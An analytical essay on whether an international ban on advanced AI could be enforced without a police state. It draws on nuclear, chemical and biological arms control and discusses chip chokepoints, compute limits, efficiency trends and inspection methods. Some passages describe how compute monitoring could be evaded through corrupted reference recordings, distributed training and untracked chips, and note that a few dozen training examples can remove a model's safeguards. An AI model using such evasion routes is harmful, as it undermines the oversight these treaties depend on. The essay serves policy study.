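The United States had to press Taiwan twice. In 1976 Taiwan promised to do no reprocessing, but some of the work resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence. The Americans then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a weapon.

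This was coercion, though a count of sanctions and wars leaves it out. It was largely secret, and no international body could review it. But the Americans mostly demanded that a particular plant close or purchase stop. They did not make Park or Taiwan's rulers, who ran dictatorships at the time, govern any differently.

The method worked only on governments that needed protection and only when Washington was willing to use it. Kennedy pressed Israel hard over its reactor at Dimona, and Israel built a bomb anyway. In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme, then resumed the aid when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful. The Soviet Union held back its own allies in Eastern Europe, so for two decades most industrial countries were allied with a superpower that strongly wanted them not to have the bomb. If allies came to doubt American protection,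 this restraint would weaken. For years, polls in South Korea have found about 70% of respondents in favour of a national bomb.

### Exempting the strongest and living with failure

A treaty that forced the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm would have needed an enforcer stronger than both. The NPT required the two superpowers only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Because it protected their lead, they could write most of it together and help impose it on others. France and China stayed outside until 1992, and nobody tried to make them join.

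The ban could also survive a few more countries getting nuclear weapons. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all have them, and none has used one in war. Other countries deterred these four much as they already deterred the Soviet Union or China. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their tests in 1998, but the United States had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell reactors and fuel to India, which had never joined the treaty.

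The governments that enforced the nuclear ban mostly did not share Russell's early fear of nuclear destruction, which would have led them to accept almost any harm to stop another country from getting the bomb. In 1994, for example, they judged a war with North Korea to be worse than the risk of a North Korean bomb. Tolerating new nuclear powers also depended partly on luck, because India and Pakistan fought a border war in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests, without using nuclear weapons. This history does not settle whether an AI ban could tolerate failure.

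### The charge of nuclear apartheid

In 1998 Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's nuclear tests in an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The charge of nuclear apartheid has several parts, and all of them could be true of a regime that is not a tyranny.

The treaty's rules are unequal, and only the date of a country's first nuclear test determines whether it is allowed the bomb. The five countries that are allowed it also hold the vetoes on the Security Council. India's special treatment in 2008 added to the grievance, because India had stayed outside the treaty and now had both the bomb and the nuclear trade that members had given up the bomb to get.

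In return, the five also promised to pursue disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says that none of them can credibly claim to be keeping that promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. None of the nuclear-armed states is negotiating any. The world's stockpile did fall from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but this was due much more to the end of the Cold War than to the NPT, and the cuts have stopped.

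The deepest part of the charge is about domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, strong states can dominate a weak one without bombing it, as long as they decide for themselves whether to hold back. The Security Council could not stop the bombing of Iran, so the complaint is not only theoretical.

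Defenders reply that governments consented. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the NPT has 191 parties. Countries joined by choice and may withdraw, unlike people under South African apartheid, who could neither choose their status nor leave it. Countries also gain from the treaty. Argentina is safer if Brazil has no bomb, even if the United States keeps its own. Many countries have gone further than the NPT requires. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean joined the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and other regions have since set up their own.

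The zones are good evidence that most countries wanted the ban itself. Their consent is a weaker answer to the complaint about the broken promise, because governments accepted unequal rules partly in return for disarmament. It is an even weaker answer to the charge of domination, because the right to leave the treaty does not protect a country that others may bomb for leaving. The charge therefore shows that the ban was unjust, but not that it brought general political control, because even Iran, the most heavily punished member in recent years, kept its own government, laws and foreign policy.

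The treaty's exemption for existing nuclear powers makes it unjust, but also helped to keep it mild. Applying the same rules to every country would have required either disarming the superpowers by force, which nobody could do, or waiting for them to agree to disarm.

### The members' complaints in 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and did not put the text forward.

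The drafting shows more about the two classes of members than the final quarrel does. While the United States, Russia and China were accusing one another of building up arsenals or avoiding talks, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations, the passages removed or weakened included criticism of arsenal modernisation and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue".

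The other members had some power. They kept wording in favour of the treaty against nuclear tests, despite American opposition. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, later warned the five that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless of what the five did.

Three failures in a row are a bad sign, but conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty carried on. The treaty's duties don't depend on a closing document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the bargain severely strained but the record on preventing the spread of weapons impressive.

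Many of the unhappy members want a stricter ban. In 2017 a group of non-nuclear states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member without exception. It took effect in 2021 and has more than seventy members. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund.

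No nuclear-armed state has joined the equal treaty, so it has not removed a single warhead. It does show that its members object to unequal rules. They have not asked for weaker inspections or the right to build a bomb, and the treaty requires them to keep the safeguards they already have.

### Chemical weapons: a ban across an ordinary industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lacks two of the nuclear regime's advantages. It exempts no country, and the materials it controls are not rare. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is used to make common plastics. Thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and dyes, is one chemical step from mustard gas.

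The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with this by sorting chemicals into lists and setting thresholds. A plant that makes tiny amounts of nerve agent for medical research faces strict limits, while a large factory making ordinary organic chemicals may only have to declare itself and accept an occasional visit. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and in a normal year the OPCW visits about 240, so an average site could expect inspectors once in twenty years. As in the nuclear regime, national officials deal with the companies. In Britain they work in the energy ministry and handle declarations, inspections and licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

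The convention also has a much stronger power in reserve, the "challenge inspection." A member that suspects another of cheating can request one at any facility or location in that country, and the suspected country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. The inspected state may still cover equipment or limit access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

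No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had preferred special missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. OPCW staff can't start an investigation on their own, so a challenge inspection happens only if a government is willing to make the accusation.

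Sudan is the latest test. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) describes a France 24 investigation that found strong evidence of chlorine attacks by the army in September 2024. Washington imposed sanctions, and Sudan set up its own committee to investigate the American allegations. In September 2026, experts were still calling for an international inquiry, while the OPCW said it was still seeking clarification (The National, *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026).

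A ban can stay limited without a narrow chokepoint. Chemical weapons controls reach into thousands of ordinary businesses, but nobody searches kitchens or watches every chemist. The ban also did not need to exempt the strongest states. Its members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023.

But the Chemical Weapons Convention could be mild partly because armies had come to see such weapons as of little use against troops with masks and suits, and the nuclear powers had a worse weapon to threaten with. The controls were much less effective when a government did want chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and went on to use sarin and chlorine against its own people. The convention does not list chlorine because it is so common in water treatment. After the Syrian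 government fell, inspectors began finding what it had hidden, including dozens of undeclared munitions in May 2026, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

The inspectors also depend on governments' willingness to fund them. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that the agency might have to pause its work in Syria.

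### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has even lighter controls.

| | Nuclear (NPT) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members that may keep the weapon | Five | None | None |
| Inspectorate | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| Routine checks | Nuclear material and plants | Chemical plants above set thresholds | None |
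| Best-known cheat | North Korea | Syria | Soviet Union |

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and they exchange some information voluntarily. A handful of UN staff support the treaty. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats.

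The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

This convention is not a tyranny, but it is poor evidence that a ban can be both mild and effective. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ, and the work looks much like vaccine research. To be as confident about germs as the IAEA is about plutonium, inspectors would need to see far more places and know far more about what individual scientists were doing. The United States moved in that direction at home after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, when it began requiring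 anyone who handles the most dangerous germs to pass an FBI check.

### How much one surviving regime can prove

The nuclear regime is a single case, and people cite it because it lasted. The chemical and biological treaties add two more cases, but the same governments run all three.

Counting three treaties that did not lead to a global police state establishes little on its own. Suppose the three were independent trials of the same risk, which is a generous assumption. If each had a 63% chance of ending in a global police state, all three would still escape about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, three successes therefore cannot rule out a risk as high as 63%. The nuclear regime alone cannot rule out a risk as high as 95%.

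However, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something must happen, so anyone who says that every lasting coercive prohibition needs a world police has to explain why the NPT has lasted without one since 1970. This objection does not apply to Barnett's argument about AI, because that argument depends on cheap computing.

The details of the nuclear case also matter more than the number of cases, because conditions varied within it. Weak demand and alliances kept West Germany from trying to build a bomb in 1976, but its officials still bugged Klaus Traube's house. The conditions that kept governments from wanting a bomb did not protect a person who might have access to the material for one.

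## Whether AI chips can be controlled as uranium and plutonium are

Uranium controls need not affect most people because every bomb needs material that only a few plants can make. Many plans for an AI ban give advanced computer chips the same role. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found several proposals to control the supply of chips much as governments control fissile material. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT.

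Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research and that people disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches us something. That is a good defence of the research, but a treaty works only if, for as long as the ban lasts, nobody can build the banned system without hardware that governments can find.

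### Few makers and large buildings

AI chips are now scarce in much the same way as fissile material. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chip factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2026 it was building about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, with optics from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss. This is a tighter chokepoint than any in the centrifuge trade, where a buyer can usually find a Western, a Chinese and a Russian supplier for each part.

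It may not stay so tight, since China is building its own chip industry. But new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, according to Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. Matthew Barnett wrote the 2023 essay that warned of a police state.)

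Large data centres are also hard to hide. Many proposals measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that draw up to 700 watts each. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for about 50,000 American homes, and the largest new sites of 2026 draw around a gigawatt. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but would have difficulty finding one with fewer than about 100, which fit in a few cabinets.

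*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 15% in China. If those two governments agreed, they could bring most of it under inspection without anyone else's help.

### What two proposals would limit

MIRI's draft treaty sets its limits in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

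The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The draft also limits hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building, and states would have 120 days to find and register them. A run of 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week, but one of 10²⁴ would take two years, so a cluster small enough to stay unregistered legally would be too slow for most banned runs.

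The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the other proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. In its timetable, as summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

Scott Alexander describes the plan's chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would publish the size of their training runs, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them.

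In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this with the American rules for sedatives such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle them register and submit to inspection, and hardly anyone else notices. He also points out that in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration began to require chip makers to check who their customers were and how securely the chips would be kept, and few people objected.

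The comparison is fair for factories and data centres. But a gram of Xanax has the same effect every year, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train a better model on the same chip.

### Why the limit has to keep falling

Physics fixes the amount of material in a bomb within fairly narrow limits. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Later designs used less, but nobody can make a nuclear weapon from a gram. AI has no known minimum of this kind. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen quickly as researchers found better algorithms and training data.

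If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the sum is simple:

*compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ*

A good gaming card does roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so it would need about 317 years to train a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the same system will need about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten, which the card could do in about two days. If efficiency improves only 1.3-fold a year, the system will still need 7 × 10²² FLOP after ten years, and the card would take about 23 years.

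The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study found that the necessary compute halves every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A newer analysis, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the fall at about sixfold a year. The lowest recent measurement, in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

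| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after 5 years (time on one card) | Compute needed after 10 years (time on one card) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP (85 years) | 7 × 10²² FLOP (23 years) |
| 1.6-fold | 9.5 × 10²² FLOP (30 years) | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP (3 years) |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (16 months) | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (2 days) |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (15 days) | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (3 minutes) |

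The three-minute figure should not be taken literally, because a trend among large training runs may not hold for tiny ones. The rates of improvement are also very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates anything from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which family of models it uses. Anson Ho, who has worked on several of these estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

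Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster inspectors would have to monitor falls as fast as the compute requirement does. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s drops to five after one year, and after three years a single H100 is over it. The gaming card, which has less than a hundredth of the power of 16 H100s, goes over the limit between the fourth and fifth years. The card would take less than three years to go over the limit if the requirement fell sixfold a year, about eleven years at 1.6-fold and about nineteen at 1.3-fold.

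Once gaming cards exceed the limit, Matthew Barnett's argument about surveillance applies, because enforcers would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do this, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

If the only dangerous systems are ones that need 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the chokepoint lasts about four years longer with threefold yearly gains in training efficiency and more than seventeen years longer with 1.3-fold gains. But nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, which is why MIRI's draft sets a low starting threshold.

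How long chips remain a chokepoint therefore depends mainly on how fast research advances under the ban. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason. Plan A would instead make companies publish the research behind their models, so that no company or government could get far ahead of the others. This would guard against a dictatorship by whoever wins the race, but it would also give the latest methods to anyone running a secret project.

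### Whether progress itself needs large computers

A ban on large training runs might slow research even without restrictions on researchers, if they need large runs to make progress. The best evidence that they do is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Gundlach that compared how much compute older and newer methods needed to train small models.

The most important comparison was between the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the newer methods would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the older ones.

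Nearly all of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have raised efficiency about 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over the same period.

If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, so a ban that stopped training runs from growing would stop some of that progress. Small runs would also gain less than the table suggests, so the gaming card would stay harmless for longer.

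However, the study's biggest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its figure for 10²³ is extrapolated across five powers of ten. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the recent progress. Better data might help small runs as much as large ones.

One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Distillation helps people catch up with existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year.

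But distillation cannot produce a capability that no larger model has yet. An AI ban would mostly cover systems that nobody has built. The slower rates are therefore probably the better guide to how long a ban could last, unless it came so late that a dangerous model already existed for others to copy.

AI itself may also speed up the research. Both proposals would let people keep using existing models, and Peter Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the work. In an early sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later.

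### Chips that nobody has counted

A ban would also have to deal with the chips that companies have already sold. About a thousand H100s, running at a realistic 40% of their top speed, could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so a thousand H100s are the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity of plutonium. According to Gomes, a network that American authorities broke up in 2025 had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in less than a year. At $40,000 each, that is 4,000 chips, enough to finish a banned run every week.

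The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for a law on tracking chips, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. Chips are more useful to a buyer than the centrifuge parts that Khan's network sold, because they arrive finished, though the buyer still needs people who can train a model on them.

Counting chips would have the same problem as counting plutonium at Rokkasho, where a 1% error can hide enough for ten bombs. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says the plan would track 98.5% of chips. That would leave 15,000 untracked for every million chips in the world, and a government that held all 15,000 could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

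Chips become obsolete within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. If every new chip went straight to a registered building, the old untracked ones would soon be a tiny share of the total. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share, so governments would still have to look for them.

Registered chips create a different risk, because a government might later break the agreement and use them. In Gan's model of a pause between two rivals, the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need a year to catch up with the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, so the leader would have much less time to discover the cheating and respond.

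With the costs that Gan assumes, the two countries have good reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. The figures are illustrations based on invented costs and benefits, not forecasts, but any pause that lets the number of chips keep growing has this problem. Governments could avoid it by limiting chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, but that would make the pause much more expensive for the chip industry and its customers.

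A developer could also split a training run among many small sites, each within the legal limit, but the chips would have to exchange a lot of data over ordinary internet connections, which are slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that one used AI chips. But if a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, that run used about 10²³, and one ten times larger would reach MIRI's limit.

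AI companies and smaller groups also keep publishing better methods for this sort of training. Peter Barnett suggests that enforcers could respond by lowering the legal limit on cluster size or by getting internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The second measure would extend enforcement beyond data centres to the internet, which everyone uses.

Phones and laptops are a more distant problem. Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to use in secret. If the share needed fell threefold each year, 5% would shrink to 0.02% in five years, but that is still more than a million devices. If the number of devices grew much faster than expected, Plan A would cap their production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Either step would affect what people could buy without requiring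 anyone to inspect the devices they already owned.

### Models that anyone can download

Limits on chips work much better against training a model than against using one. Peter Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone publishes a model's trained parameters, controlling large data centres no longer limits who can use it.

These open-weight models are close behind the best commercial ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2026 that open-weight models would need another 6 to 12 months to match the strongest American models of the time. On either estimate, a ban that started in December 2026 would have left the public with models no more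 than about a year behind the best commercial ones.

Governments could not recall a model once it had been published. The largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors measure the uranium, but nobody can reliably prove that they have deleted every copy of a model. A limit on training compute also would not stop people from making a published model more dangerous. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

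Gomes nevertheless opposes simply restricting open-weight models. Only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips in 2024, and downloaded models give the others a way to use AI without depending on a foreign company. Restrictions could also push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips, but existing chips would lack them and can run models that people have already downloaded.

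Both MIRI's draft and Plan A would let people keep existing open-weight models. MIRI's draft would let people run them but would ban large amounts of further training. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would not have anyone's computer searched for old ones. This keeps enforcers out of private homes, but it is safe only if no model released before the ban is dangerous, and those models will be more capable the longer governments wait.

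## What inspectors of an AI ban would need to see

On paper, an AI inspectorate could have a mandate nearly as narrow as the IAEA's. The IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and the inspectorate would check that nobody diverts AI chips to banned training runs. It would not regulate what people ask a chatbot or what a company charges for one.

Keeping the inspections themselves that narrow would be harder. An inspector who measures a can of plutonium learns very little about anything else. Arms control has often relied on measurements of this kind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off.

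Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. A limit on training compute avoids that problem, because inspectors would count operations instead of judging danger. But a chip training a banned model looks exactly like one running a model to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know something about what a chip is computing.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

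*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the IAEA, which has the same two jobs an AI inspectorate would have. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing is what the operator says it is and that the rules allow it. They would also have to confirm that no undeclared computing is taking place in secret buildings or on spare chips at known sites.

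Searching for secret buildings mostly involves satellite pictures, electricity bills and sales records. Checking declared sites is more intrusive. A visit to a reactor reveals something about its design and fuel, but a data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' conversations and an intelligence agency's files, sometimes on the same chips.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all the training code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues expect the data to include health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified material, so the draft requires supervised access and bars inspectors from taking storage devices away.

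The IAEA may share the details of a country's nuclear plants only with its own Board and with staff who need them. But under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so a Brazilian company that trained a medium-sized model would be revealing its work to two foreign governments.

The draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues have in mind military and intelligence data centres, and they admit that other members might find the lighter checks unfair. A military data centre is also an obvious place for a government to hide a banned training run.

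### Checking without reading everything

Researchers have proposed several checks that would reveal less, but few are ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority still needed years of research, although letting inspectors into the building could often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-based methods and concluded that those a treaty would need most were the least mature.

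Governments could start counting chips right away. Inspectors would visit data centres, list the chips they found and install cameras to make sure none left. A count shows how much computing power a company has, but not what the company does with it. It also leaves out any chips the inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a tally by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest but might still miss about a million.

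Inspectors can learn a little about the work itself from electricity use. A site's meter can show that large computers are running, but not whether they are training an AI model or simulating the climate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a more detailed measurement on a single Nvidia chip. A sensor on the power supply recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and software later flagged any readings that didn't match the recording. The software caught every scored episode of hidden training, typically within a few seconds, and gave one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work.

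At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain. The bigger weakness is that if the operator corrupts the original recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

Inspectors could also monitor network traffic, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent training, by connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. This is probably the least intrusive way to control what chips do, because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. However, it would stop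 working if developers found better ways to train models over slow connections.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses instead on the link between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data that passes through this link. It reveals almost nothing by itself, but it can later show whether an operator has altered its records of the data.

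The chips could also keep records. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to withstand tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then chip-making might no longer be concentrated enough to control. Ansari argues that the records need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a trace, which is also how the IAEA's seals work.

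A more ambitious chip design would let an inspector's program examine the model and data but would release only a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried an early form of this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and a government might not trust chips designed by its rival.

The most thorough technical check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a log of each job, and inspectors run a random sample again to see whether they get the same results. They then do a sum much like the IAEA's material balance:

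*chip-hours available − chip-hours of verified work = chip-hours unaccounted for*

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of the chips' time. The missing 1% equals 1,000 chips working around the clock, enough for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP every month.

Re-running the logged work exposes the most confidential information, because the logs would contain models, code and users' questions. Inspectors would need a computing site that both governments trusted to keep that information secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

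Inspectors could also get information from people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and MIRI's draft would cancel secrecy agreements that stopped staff from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues think the success of these programmes would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. They also suggest interviewing staff, perhaps with improved lie detectors, but warn that governments could abuse them. In the 1970s, the company Kerr-McGee abused cruder lie detectors by using them to question nuclear workers about their union.

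### Letting the inspectors in

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, argues that inspections need not wait for better technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI agents would help them search. Much of this material already exists, because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

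This would let inspectors enforce much finer rules than a limit on compute. For example, they could restrict how long AI agents work without supervision, or which skills a company improves after a model's main training. But finer rules require inspectors to read more of the company's work.

Choussat and Khoja reply that the loss of privacy is smaller than it looks, because rival governments can already steal AI companies' secrets through hackers and bribed staff. This is a fair point about trade secrets, but it doesn't address the privacy of employees whose messages foreign officials would gain the right to read. Russian and American inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades, as Choussat and Khoja also point out, but counting warheads did not require reading the officers' mail.

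### When the ban covers research

MIRI's draft would also restrict research, to keep its limits on computing from becoming obsolete. Scher and colleagues list four kinds of work:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI;
- ways to spread training across many sites or evade the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for more powerful or efficient chips.

An international office would class each project as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would have to monitor controlled projects. They would have to stop prohibited research in their territory, and they could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

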